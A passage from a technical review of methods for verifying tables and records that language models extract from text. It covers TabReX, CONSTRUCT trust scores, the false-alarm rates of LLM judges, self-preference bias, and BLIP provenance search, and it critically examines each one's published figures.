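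Anvekar and colleagues tested the extraction step on 30 short summaries, for which people had written 364 triples. They scored three models by F1, which combines the share of extracted triples that are right with the share of the human triples that the model found. When triples had to match exactly, F1 was only 0.24 to 0.26, because the models worded them differently from the people. When a language model judged whether triples matched in meaning, F1 rose to 0.84 for Gemma-4-26B, 0.87 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.91 for GPT-5-nano, the small OpenAI model that TabReX uses by default. Comparing numerical representations of the triples' meaning instead gave 0.81 to 0.90.

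An F1 of 0.91 is good, but with an average of 12 triples, it means roughly one missed fact and one spurious fact per summary, if the two kinds of error are equally common. GPT-5-nano also recovered only 79% of the subjects in the human triples. Part of that shortfall may come from differences in wording, since the measure counted overlapping words.

The researchers then computed TabReX scores from the human triples and from each model's triples. The average score changed by less than 1%. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relation, was 0.82 for GPT-5-nano, 0.71 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma. They conclude that the score is stable whichever model extracts the triples. That seems fair for averages over many tables, but at these correlations individual tables can still change rank, and the study does not measure how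 often TabReX wrongly flags a single entry.

Like TEN's coverage measure, TabReX penalizes a table for leaving out material that doesn't belong in it. It would turn the basketball report's remarks about injuries and playoff places into triples and count them as missing, because its formula doesn't depend on which fields the user asked for. Setting β_M to zero would remove the penalty, but the score would no longer measure coverage.

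### Breaking a table into statements or questions

Triples are one way to divide a table into checkable facts. An earlier method, TabEval, uses sentences. Ramu, Garimella and Bandyopadhyay (2024), in *Is This a Bad Table?*, had GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus turn each table into simple statements, and did the same for an answer key. A smaller model then scored how strongly each statement from one table entails each statement from the other. With *N* statements *p* from the output and *M* statements *g* from the key, precision is

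$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le M} \text{score}(p_i, g_j)$$

Each statement gets the score of its best match in the key. Recall instead gives each statement in the key the score of its best match among the statements being checked, then averages these scores. Three annotators rated GPT-4's statements for 120 tables at 4.67 out of 5 for correctness and 4.87 for coverage, so converting a table into statements was fairly reliable even then.

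The choice between TabEval and an older measure can change which model scores higher. On a set of Wikipedia tables with written descriptions, GPT-4 scored 69 on TabEval and a specially trained Llama 2 model scored 56. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in separate cells, they scored 42 and 63. Ramu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 lost points on BERTScore for using different headings. Human ratings of the overall quality of GPT-4's tables correlated at 0.36 to 0.37 with TabEval and 0.12 with BERTScore. This supports their view, though neither correlation is high.

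TabEval compares the output with a key, so it would accept the Magic's 21 points in the fourth quarter, which are in Rotowire's key. It can also penalize facts that the text does support. Ahuja and colleagues found this with their method, Map&Make, which sometimes added columns such as injury status. With GPT-4o and no worked example in the prompt, Map&Make's team tables scored 44 for correctness on TabEval, against 57 for a plain step-by-step prompt. Ahuja and colleagues also used AutoQA, in which a model writes questions from the source text and tries to answer them from the tables. Map&Make's tables gave the right answer 77% of the time, against 70% for the plain prompt. AutoQA measures only coverage, so an invented entry lowers the score only if it leads to a wrong answer. Ramu and colleagues planned a version of TabEval that would compare the statements with the source text directly.

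QuestEval generates questions from both the source and the output, and tests whether each contains the answers to the other's questions. In *Data-QuestEval*, Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021) adapted it to the reverse task of writing text from data. Applied to the basketball tables, QuestEval could generate a question about how many points the Magic scored in the fourth quarter, and the report would not contain the answer.

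In arXiv2Table, a benchmark of 1,957 tables that compare scientific papers, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2025) use questions to check generated tables against an answer key. GPT-4o writes yes/no questions about every column, every cell and ten random pairs of cells in the key, then answers them from the generated table. The share of "yes" answers is the recall. Precision is the same share when the questions come from the generated table and the answers from the key. The questions about pairs test relations between cells, such as which of two methods uses more data. TabReX doesn't test these relations directly. People who answered 300 of the questions for each generation method agreed with GPT-4o at least 97% of the time.

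When GPT-4o built tables with the researchers' own method, the tables preserved 67% of the key's cells, but only 46% of the tables' cells could be confirmed from the key. Each of the other 54% may be wrong or invented, or it may be a true fact that the key's author left out. Wang and colleagues note that content beyond the key gets no credit. Their method ends by checking each filled cell against the papers and replacing unsupported values with "N/A". If that step works, many of the unconfirmed cells may be correct.

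*TABXEVAL* (Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to TabReX and comes from the same research group. It aligns the rows, columns and cells of the output with an answer key, first by rules and then with a language model, and penalizes missing, extra and differing content.

### A benchmark of altered tables

To compare these measures, Anvekar and colleagues collected 710 tables from six sources, including financial reports, hospital records, Wikipedia and Rotowire. A language model wrote code that altered each table in twelve ways. Six alterations preserve the facts, for example by reordering rows, rewording cells or converting units. The other six change them, for example by deleting columns, swapping data or shifting numbers. The paper reports 9,120 altered tables, but twelve alterations of 710 tables make only 8,520. The larger figure also counts the 600 original tables from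 four of the sources, but not the 110 from the other two. The *TabReX* code repository describes the data as original tables plus twelve alterations of each.

The alterations have three levels of difficulty, ranging from a single change to three or more at once. The instructions call for shifting numbers by 5–10% at the easy level and 20–50% at the hard level. Among tables with changed facts, the "hard" ones therefore often contain more and larger errors, which should be easier to notice. The instructions also allow a weak change, such as a misspelling, only alongside a stronger one. The design makes little provision for tables with one slightly wrong number, the case that worries most users.

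The source texts are artificial too. A language model wrote a summary of four to seven sentences from each table, so almost everything in the text belongs in the table. However, the summary may omit much of the table's content. The benchmark's Rotowire tables average about 60 cells, but their summaries contain only about 14 numbers, so even an unaltered table could include many facts that its source text doesn't support. This matters less for ranking versions of one table, since they share most of the resulting penalty, but the benchmark can't measure how well TabReX identifies individual invented entries.

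### Agreement with human rankings

The main test compares each measure's ranking of the altered tables with a human ranking. The table below gives the rank correlations on this benchmark, on a smaller benchmark of 50 tables that Pancholi and colleagues built for TabXEval, and on a set of tables that models generated from text. ROUGE-L, included for comparison, measures overlap in word sequences.

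| Measure | Needs an answer key | TabReX's benchmark | TabXEval's benchmark | Generated tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabReX | No | 0.75 | | 0.39 |
| QuestEval | No | 0.63 | | 0.28 |
| TabXEval | Yes | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| TabEval | Yes | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Exact match | Yes | 0.46 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

On its own benchmark, TabReX comes close to TabXEval without using an answer key. It also separates tables more finely, with a tie rate of 14% compared with 45% for TabXEval. On generated tables, TabReX has the highest correlation, but it is a modest 0.39, and simple word overlap is second at 0.33. Each measure's results vary so much between test sets that none of these figures is a reliable guide to performance on a new kind of document.

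The human rankings also followed rules very similar to TabReX's. The annotators, some of whom co-wrote the paper, had instructions to treat missing columns as the most serious fault, followed by extra columns, then rows, then cells, and to consider the size of wrong values last. The code repository describes part of the comparison as one with "human ranking heuristics". A high correlation therefore partly shows that the formula reproduces the annotators' instructions. People who cared most about wrong numbers might have ranked the tables quite differently.

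Anvekar and colleagues also compared how well the measures separate harmful changes from harmless ones at the easy and hard levels. The performance of TabReX and TabXEval changed little between the two. Exact match became much less sensitive on hard cases, as did P-Score, in which a language model rates a table from 0 to 10. QuestEval often penalized harmless reordering. The paper shows these results only in a chart, without the underlying figures.

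Finally, the TabReX paper uses the metric to compare models and prompts. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did clearly better than a smaller Gemma model on individual cells, especially numbers, but its lead was smaller on rows and columns. Versions of InternVL3.5 that reasoned before answering were more precise but covered less. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the numbers but sometimes made the tables less consistent, while Map&Make gave more balanced results. Map&Make comes from the same group as TabReX, and the metric's correlation with human rankings of such tables was only 0.39, so people need to confirm these differences by checking the entries against the text.

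## Asking a second model to judge each field: CONSTRUCT

An alternative to string search and triple matching is to give a second language model, the verifier, the source text and the finished record and ask it which fields are wrong. The verifier can recognize that 2024-02-12 and "February 12, 2024" are the same date, and it can notice when a number in the record refers to something else in the source, but it can also make mistakes.

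*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes CONSTRUCT, a method that asks a second model to judge each field. It gives each field, and the record as a whole, a trustworthiness score between 0 and 1, so reviewers can start with the lowest scores. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which sells the method, and most of the evidence for it comes from their own tests.

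In the main CONSTRUCT example, the source text is one sentence about a payment of $1,530.00 USD to Brightstone Manufacturing for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. Two entries in the record contradict this sentence, and both get low scores.

| Field | Value in the record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Brightstone Manufacturing | 0.99 |
| Invoice date | 2024-02-31 | 0.03 |
| Total amount | 1530.50 | 0.16 |
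| Currency | USD | 0.98 |

### Five questions about one record

CONSTRUCT sends the verifier five prompts in parallel. Each contains the original instructions, the source text, the schema and the record, but sets a different task. Depending on the prompt, the verifier scores only the record, only the fields, or both.

| Call | Task for the verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argue that the record might be wrong, then rate it from 0 to 100 | Record score |
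| 2 | Rate each field from 0 to 100 | Field scores |
| 3 | Rate each field in words, from "Certain" (1) to "Likely Incorrect" (0) | Field scores |
| 4 | List the incorrect fields, then rate the record from 0 to 100 | Both |
| 5 | Assess the evidence for each field, list the incorrect ones, then rate the record from 0 to 10 | Both |

Calls 4 and 5 each return a list of suspect fields. CONSTRUCT gives each field on the list a score of 0.1 and every other field 0.9. A field's final score is the average of its scores from calls 2 to 5. Suppose call 2 rates a field at 30 out of 100, call 3 rates it "Uncertain" (0.25), and calls 4 and 5 both list it. The final score is then (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 4, or about 0.19.

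The record's score is the average of five numbers. Calls 1, 4 and 5 each supply one directly. The other two are harmonic means, one of the field scores from call 2 and one of those from call 3. For *n* fields with scores *S₁* to *Sₙ*, the harmonic mean is

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{S_1} + \frac{1}{S_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{S_n}}$$

Low scores pull this mean down sharply, which suits the purpose because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. The four invoice scores give

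$$H = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{0.99} + \frac{1}{0.03} + \frac{1}{0.16} + \frac{1}{0.98}} \approx 0.10$$

Their ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 0.54, which would make a record with two wrong fields out of four look like a toss-up.

The published score for the invoice record is 0.18, while the calculation above gives 0.10. That calculation takes the harmonic mean of the final field scores. CONSTRUCT instead takes one harmonic mean for call 2 and another for call 3, then averages them with the three direct ratings, which can be higher. The example may also come from a different version of the software, because the invoice has field scores of 0.99 and 0.03, and the published formula keeps field scores between 0.05 and 0.95 when all five calls return. *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025), an article about Cleanlab's product, the Trustworthy Language Model, gives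 the same scores.

The harmonic mean is less sensitive to a single low field score in long records. If one field scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.95, the mean is 0.17 for a record of four fields but 0.72 for one of 56. Users with long records should therefore also check the field scores.

### Errors that a string search would accept

Some published examples show what a verifier adds to a string search. In one financial text, a company writes that Crestview could sell "its stake in us". GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, entered "us" as a location and left the company field blank. A string search would accept the location because the word is in the text, and it would have nothing to look up for the blank. CONSTRUCT gave the location a score of 0.19 and the blank 0.05. Another text announces that a sex education seminar has moved. The model entered "sex" as a person's sex, and CONSTRUCT gave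 that field 0.05.

In one example, a model made a record from a shopkeeper's phone call to an insurance company about a customer who slipped on a wet floor. The call identified no insured property, but the model added an object numbered OBJ-000001. CONSTRUCT gave that field a score of 0.25 and the whole record 0.64, so someone who reviews only records scoring below 0.5 would miss the error.

CONSTRUCT scores only the top-level fields of a record, so all the values nested inside a field share one score. In an insurance claim, for example, the header is a single field containing the claim number, two dates, the caller's name and the means of contact. If the basketball team table were one field of a larger record, the Magic's unsupported 21 would share its score with six supported entries. That score alone could not identify the unsupported cell, though the short explanation the verifier also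 writes for each field might.

The prompts instruct the verifier to judge whether values are correct, not whether the source text supports them, so it might accept a true value that the text does not give. Call 2 partly guards against this by instructing the verifier to rate any value it can't verify no higher than 50.

### One call for all fields or one for each

Goh and Mueller found that a separate call for each field works better than the simpler design of asking the verifier to score every field in a single call. They argue that, for each field, the verifier has to find the value, the part of the schema that governs it, the relevant instruction, and the passage in the document. In a single call, it must divide its attention among all the fields, without having learned which ones need the most work. This is plausible, but their experiments compare only the results of the two designs and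 do not examine what happens inside the model.

When asked for one rating of the whole record, the verifier tends to overlook some fields. A prompt that requires a score for every field catches some of the errors in those fields, so CONSTRUCT combines both kinds of prompt.

Separate calls use many tokens because each one has to include the document again. A record with 56 fields needs 56 calls, compared with five for CONSTRUCT. One company told Goh and Mueller that it had hit its provider's usage limits when it tried separate calls on financial documents with more than 50 fields. But separate calls can take fewer calls than CONSTRUCT on short records. An insurance claim with four top-level fields needs only four, one fewer than CONSTRUCT makes.

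Any verifier adds time. In *DTScribe* (2026), a system that extracts descriptions of digital twins, adding a judge raised processing time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds but improved accuracy by only about 2%.

### Accuracy by field and by record

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four datasets. They wrote two themselves and corrected two existing ones, after finding many mistakes in the answer keys of public benchmarks. *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* (2025) describes these mistakes. The tasks are to extract financial entities from business texts, personal data from messages, and details from insurance claims, and to describe small data tables by their row counts, column types and similar properties. GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the records.

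The CONSTRUCT paper reports field accuracy, the share of fields that are right, and document accuracy, the share of records in which every field is right.

| Dataset | Top-level fields | GPT-5, fields right | GPT-5, records right | All five models, records right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial entities | 7 | 94.9% | 70% | 42–70% |
| Personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 46% | 26–46% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 30% | 30–40% |
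| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 76% | 28–77% |

GPT-5 gets 97.9% of the personal-data fields right, but it gets every field right in only 46% of records. If all 56 fields count and errors are independent, about 30% of records (0.979^56) would be perfect. The actual share is higher, so the errors must cluster in certain records. The average is about 1.2 wrong fields per record, or about 2.2 among the 54% of records that contain errors.

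Fields that are correctly left blank also account for much of the field accuracy. In the sample record for this dataset, the message gives values for only four of the 56 fields. A model that left every field blank would get 52 of them right, for a field accuracy of 93%.

According to Goh and Mueller, scoring lets companies review the least trustworthy 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. That share would be too small on their benchmark. Even the best result in the table has errors in 23% of records, so reviewing 5% of records would miss most of the faulty ones, however good the ranking. The companies' own documents may be easier, but the paper gives no error rates for them.

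### How well the scores rank errors

The main measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong field gets a lower trust score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative trust scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invoice has two wrong fields and two correct ones, which makes four wrong-correct pairs. The wrong field has the lower score in every pair, so the AUROC is 1.

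In Goh and Mueller's charts, CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole records in all 20 combinations of dataset and model. For single fields, it consistently ranked first, followed by separate calls for each field and then one call for all fields. Removing any one of CONSTRUCT's five calls lowered its AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%, and adding further calls raised it by less than 1%. The company article claims "25% greater precision/recall" than the alternatives, but this combines precision and recall into one figure, although they usually trade off against each other.

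All these tests used GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier, for both CONSTRUCT and the rival judges, so the result can't be due to different models, but it might be due to different prompts. The rival judges used a general-purpose prompt that covers helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. CONSTRUCT's prompts focus on wrong, missing or unverifiable values and include an instruction to be strict. A single-call judge with equally strict instructions might have performed closer to CONSTRUCT.

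*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) gives exact figures for simpler confidence scores but does not compare them with CONSTRUCT. GPT-4o extracted fields from business invoices and got about 27% of them wrong. On a test set of 267 fields, the AUROC was 0.692 for the model's stated confidence, 0.705 for the average probability it assigned to the tokens it wrote, and 0.744 for agreement among five repeated extractions.

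Kumar's own method reached an AUROC of 0.928. It reads each invoice twice, once by asking for each field by name and once by asking what values the document contains. Asking by name tends to produce invented values for absent fields, while the open question tends to miss fields that do not stand out, so a disagreement between the two answers is a useful warning. The method combines these disagreements with signs of poor text recognition, which alone gave 0.896. It needs training on fields that people have marked as right or wrong, and its AUROC fell to 0.858 on shop receipts. Kumar, like Goh and Mueller, works for a company in this business.

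AUROC does not show where to set the cut-off. In the record with the sex education seminar, the model wrote "NE Northeast" where the answer key has "Northeast", and CONSTRUCT gave that field 0.75. It gave the correct map coordinates in the same record 0.95. The pair counts as a success under AUROC because the error scored lower, but a reviewer who checks only fields below 0.5 would miss it.

### Missed errors and false alarms

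A verifier can accept a wrong value or flag a correct one. In *The false positive problem*, Billa, Hu and Agarwal (2026) measured both kinds of error. They converted tables from public documents into HTML, then rendered the HTML as images, so each image had to match its code. This gave 538 correct pairs. They made 538 faulty pairs by adding one error, such as a misspelling or a missing column, to each correct pair, and had seven models judge them all.

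The judges reported errors in correct tables at what Billa and colleagues call "non-trivial rates". One table contained the misspelled words "Pre-Primany" and "Primany", but five models read them as "Pre-Primary" and "Primary" and so rejected the matching code. In a source check, the same kind of misreading could lead a verifier to approve a value that the source text does not contain.

GPT-5.6 Luna raised relatively few false alarms, but it had trouble finding the added errors and approved a table in which every cell with letters had become bold and italic. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best choice when avoiding false alarms matters most; GPT-5.6 Sol raised more than twice as many as Opus did. Billa and colleagues work for Reducto, which sells document-processing software. Their test compares tables with images of tables, so it doesn't measure how well a verifier checks a value against a page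 of prose.

An independent study comes closer to that task and uses the same verifier as CONSTRUCT. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim in the answers with passages from European treatment guidelines. The researchers examined all 606 claims that the verifier flagged on the first pass, counting repeats across setups. They found that 284 were real errors, 235 were correct, and 87 agreed with another source or another version of the guidelines.

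To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included extra doubtful cases. After correcting for that, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 missed errors, more than the 284 the verifier caught, although the interval also includes totals below 284. The missed errors were small. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and a mistake like that would be just as easy to miss in a table cell.

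GPT-4.1-mini had only five short passages for each claim, and it might do better with a complete document. Other research suggests that having the right evidence makes a large difference. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could detect when a technical standard had gone out of date. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 correct answers, and a Gemini model flagged 6. When the prompt included the correct entry from the official record, neither model flagged any correct answers.

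An answer key can help for the same reason. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes overlooked misquoted table values because it was swayed by the response it was judging, and supplying the right answer made it check more carefully. In *Beyond String Matching* (2026), scores from a judge that compared tables with an answer key had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings. But someone who already has an answer key for a document doesn't need to extract the data again.

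Without a key, the same judge may rate the same table differently from one call to the next. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, found that three repeated ratings of the same table were identical only 68.6% of the time. On financial tables, picking the version with the highest rating gave worse results on average than keeping the first draft. CONSTRUCT averages over five calls, which should reduce this noise.

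### Few errors, many false alarms

When few entries are wrong, even a good verifier can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that a share *e* of all fields is wrong, and that the verifier flags a share *d* of the wrong fields and a share *f* of the correct ones. The share of flags that point to real errors is

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{e\,d}{e\,d + (1-e)\,f}$$

The table below applies this to 10,000 fields and a verifier that flags 90% of wrong fields and 5% of correct ones. The first three error rates are those of GPT-5 in Goh and Mueller's benchmark, and the last is hypothetical.

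| Fields that are wrong | Real errors flagged | Correct fields flagged | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.3% (insurance claims) | 2,097 | 384 | 85% |
| 5.1% (financial entities) | 459 | 475 | 49% |
| 2.1% (personal data) | 189 | 490 | 28% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. With personal data, a reviewer checking the flagged fields would see more than two correct ones for every wrong one, and the ratio would get worse with a better extraction model. For half of the flagged fields to be wrong at an error rate of 2.1%, the verifier could flag no more than about 1.9% of the correct fields. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on the error rate.

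The cardiology study shows the same effect in practice. If the estimate of missed errors is right, GPT-4.1-mini flagged only about 1.7% of the correct claims. Because correct claims were so common, those false alarms still made up 39% of its flags.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates for whole records. It tests verifiers on bibliography entries, which have fields for author, title, venue and year. More than half of the test entries were fake or wrong, far more than in a real bibliography, so the last column below recalculates the results for a collection in which 2% are fake or wrong.

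| Verifier | Bad records flagged | Good records flagged | Real errors among flags at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 1 in 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 1 in 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 1 in 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1 in 39 |

These models had to rely on memory instead of a source text, so a verifier given the document should raise fewer false alarms. But access to evidence does not always reduce them. When GPT-5.1 could look up records in databases, it found more of the bad ones (96.7% instead of 83.7%) but also flagged more of the good ones (47.8% instead of 41.1%), because it tended to flag a record as soon as one search found nothing.

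Running a rule-based program first and sending only the unresolved entries to a language model worked better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this method flagged 99.0% of the bad records and 3.7% of the good ones. At the 2% error rate, about one flag in three would be a real error. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. For extracted tables, the first stage could be a string search with unit conversion and arithmetic tests, but, as in TOPBENCH, the language model would not check wrong values that passed the first stage.

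Checking flagged claims with a second model also removes some false alarms. Masimov and colleagues gave the 606 flagged claims to GPT-5.4, which also rejected 383 of them. Of those 383, 234 were real errors, so requiring both models to agree would raise the share of flagged claims that are real errors from 47% to 61%. It would also miss 50 errors that GPT-4.1-mini had caught.

False alarms do more damage when a program acts on them without a human check. In the cardiology system, GPT-5.4 rewrote every claim that the verifier flagged. Of the 49 real errors remaining in the final answers, 17 came from these corrections. A system that automatically replaces low-scoring fields could introduce errors in the same way.

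### When a model judges its own output

Verifiers can also be too lenient with their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on yes-or-no questions that a program could settle, such as whether an answer avoided commas or whether code passed a test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no preference.

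For questions about following instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges were significantly above 1. For code, most were significantly above 1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.78 and GPT-5 at about 20. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on code 97% of the time, but it was far more likely to pass failing code if it had written the code itself. One possible reason is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code misunderstands it again when judging that code.

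Extraction could have the same weakness, since a model that misreads a column heading when extracting may misread it again when judging. In Goh and Mueller's tests, GPT-4.1-mini judged its own records and those of the other four models. It caught its own mistake about "us" in the Crestview text, so the problem is not inevitable, but Goh and Mueller chose that example to show the method working.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Judging one criterion at a time made the bias slightly worse than judging all of them together. Separate calls for each field might therefore find more errors overall but be more lenient toward errors the verifier made itself.

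CONSTRUCT's five calls all go to the same model. Averaging them reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it can't correct a misreading that the model repeats every time. A different, stronger model may still make some of the same misreadings. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 reviewed the 235 correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly flagged, and it also rejected 113 of them.

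## Finding the passage behind a value: BLIP and police records

A reviewer can use a trust score to decide which entries to check first, but still has to find the right place in the document. Another kind of check finds the passage behind each value (its provenance) and leaves a person to judge whether the passage supports the value.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, describe a method of this kind called BLIP. They work with journalists who are collecting the names of officers who used force in more than 3,500 California police cases. When asked who had used force in one 35-page case file, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave a single name, which the paper changes to "Officer Anderson, Maya". A wrong name could accuse an innocent officer, so the journalists often read the whole file to check. An engineer on the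 project wrote a search for keywords such as "Officer" and "Captain". The search made the review seven times faster, but missed relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones.

Lin and colleagues put the task at over 1.5 million pages. That seems to be the whole public collection, which LAist puts at nearly 12,000 cases, including shootings and misconduct. Nobody could check every extracted value in a collection that large by reading. According to Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*, staff test the models on hand-made samples from every year and every type of agency, and review every case the software flags as misconduct.

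### The same answer from less text

Suppose a model *L* answers a question *Q* from a text *T*. A part *P* of the text is a verifiable provenance if the same model gives the same answer from *P* alone:

$$L(P, Q) \equiv L(T, Q)$$

The symbol ≡ means that the answers agree in meaning, as "2012" and "year 2012" do. A verifier model decides this when the wording differs. The whole text always meets the condition, so a useful passage must also be short. A provenance is minimal if removing any single sentence *s* changes the answer:

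$$L(P \setminus \{s\}, Q) \not\equiv L(T, Q) \quad \text{for every } s \in P$$

Programmers use the same two conditions in delta debugging, a technique for shrinking files that crash software. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) traces the technique to bug reports for the Mozilla browser.

This invented police report shows how BLIP searches for a minimal passage:

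1. Three officers answered a call about a fight outside a bar.
2. Sergeant Dunn arrived first.
3. Officer Cole spoke to the owner.
4. Officer Reyes told a man to leave, and he pushed her.
5. She struck him once with her baton.
6. An ambulance took him to hospital.
7. Officer Cole photographed the baton.
8. Sergeant Dunn closed the case in May.

Asked which officer used force, the model answers "Reyes" from the full report. BLIP divides the text into equal blocks, here of two sentences each, and ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and answer. Suppose sentences 5 and 6 rank first, followed by 3 and 4. In the pruning phase, BLIP adds blocks in that order until the model answers "Reyes" again. In the refinement phase, it tries to delete the remaining sentences, starting from the end.

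| Sentences given to the model | Answer | What BLIP does |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | No officer named | Adds the next block |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | Reyes | Starts deleting |
| 3, 4, 5 | Reyes | Drops sentence 6 |
| 3, 4 | No officer used force | Keeps sentence 5 |
| 3, 5 | Cole | Keeps sentence 4 |
| 4, 5 | Reyes | Drops sentence 3 |

A second pass shows that neither sentence 4 nor sentence 5 is enough on its own, so BLIP returns both. A reviewer can check the name by reading two sentences instead of eight.

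On real documents, BLIP uses 20 blocks. If about eight of them fail to reproduce the answer, it switches to a binary search over the ranked list. When many sentences remain after pruning, it deletes one, then two, then four at a time, and returns to one after a failure. Deleting from the end also saves money because the start of the prompt stays the same, and providers charge less for text they have just processed.

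Deleting one sentence at a time from the full document would also produce a minimal passage, but on scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens, this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. Testing every possible combination of sentences would be even slower and more expensive, since even the eight-sentence report has 256 combinations.

### Where deletion can get stuck

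The search works best when adding more of the document to a sufficient passage never changes the answer. Lin and colleagues call such a task strongly monotonic. When they added randomly chosen sentences to minimal passages, the answer stayed the same 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A weaker condition requires only that, for each sufficient passage, the rest of the document can be added one sentence at a time in some order without changing the answer. That held for 96% to 100% of tasks.

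If a task is not monotonic, BLIP may return more than it needs to. Suppose a four-sentence text gives the answer only when it is whole, when it is cut to sentences 1 to 3, or when it is cut to sentence 1. BLIP drops sentence 4 and then returns the other three, because removing any one of them changes the answer.

The paper's theorem that the weaker condition rules out such dead ends is incorrect. Suppose sentences 1 and 4 together also give the answer, as do sentences 1, 2 and 4. Every sufficient passage can then grow into the full text, yet BLIP can still stop at sentences 1 to 3. Strong monotonicity rules this out. The practical harm is small, since a reviewer would only have to read some extra sentences.

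### Asking the model where it looked

Asking the model which sentences support its answer takes less computation, as does retrieving the sentences closest in meaning to the question. Lin and colleagues tested both methods on 500 question-document pairs from each of five collections. The table shows how often the resulting passage reproduced the original answer.

| Source of the passage | Qasper (scientific papers) | Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | CUAD (contracts) | PubMedQA (medical research) |
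|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 68% | 65% | 59% | 71% |
| Named by GPT-4o | 65% | 77% | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Named by Gemini 2 Flash | 41% | 37% | 61% | 55% | 68% |
| Retrieved, 1% of the text | 19% | 17% | 12% | 23% | 9% |
| Retrieved, 5% of the text | 46% | 41% | 35% | 39% | 24% |
| Retrieved, 10% of the text | 78% | 69% | 55% | 62% | 49% |

Even GPT-4o, the best of the three models, named an insufficient passage for at least a fifth of the questions in every collection. Retrieval did better as it returned more text, but the reviewer then had more to read.

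These models are now old. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, many of them much newer, on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines. A program checked that the quotations were genuine, and a verifier model judged whether they supported every detail of the claim. The last column below shows the result after a further search of the same guideline sections for better quotations.

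| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported | After a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Newer models can copy a quotation accurately, but they often quote too little. Nearly all of Opus's other quotations supported part of the claim, and the further search usually found the missing evidence. In the police report example, the quotation "She struck him once with her baton" is also accurate but incomplete, because it doesn't name Reyes.

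This study's percentages are not comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, who measure whether passages reproduce answers rather than whether quotations support claims. A table entry is also usually shorter than a clinical claim, which may make it easier to support. Still, an extraction system should check separately that a quotation exists and that it supports the value. *BatteryLake* (2026), a project on battery aging data, requires its extractor to leave a field blank unless both conditions are met. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) includes a manual audit of 100 quotations that checks only whether they support the values.

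### Short passages at about the cost of a second question

BLIP's passages were much shorter than the documents they came from. The figures below are for the recommended version with GPT-4o-mini. A cost of 1.3 means the search added 1.3 times the cost of the original question.

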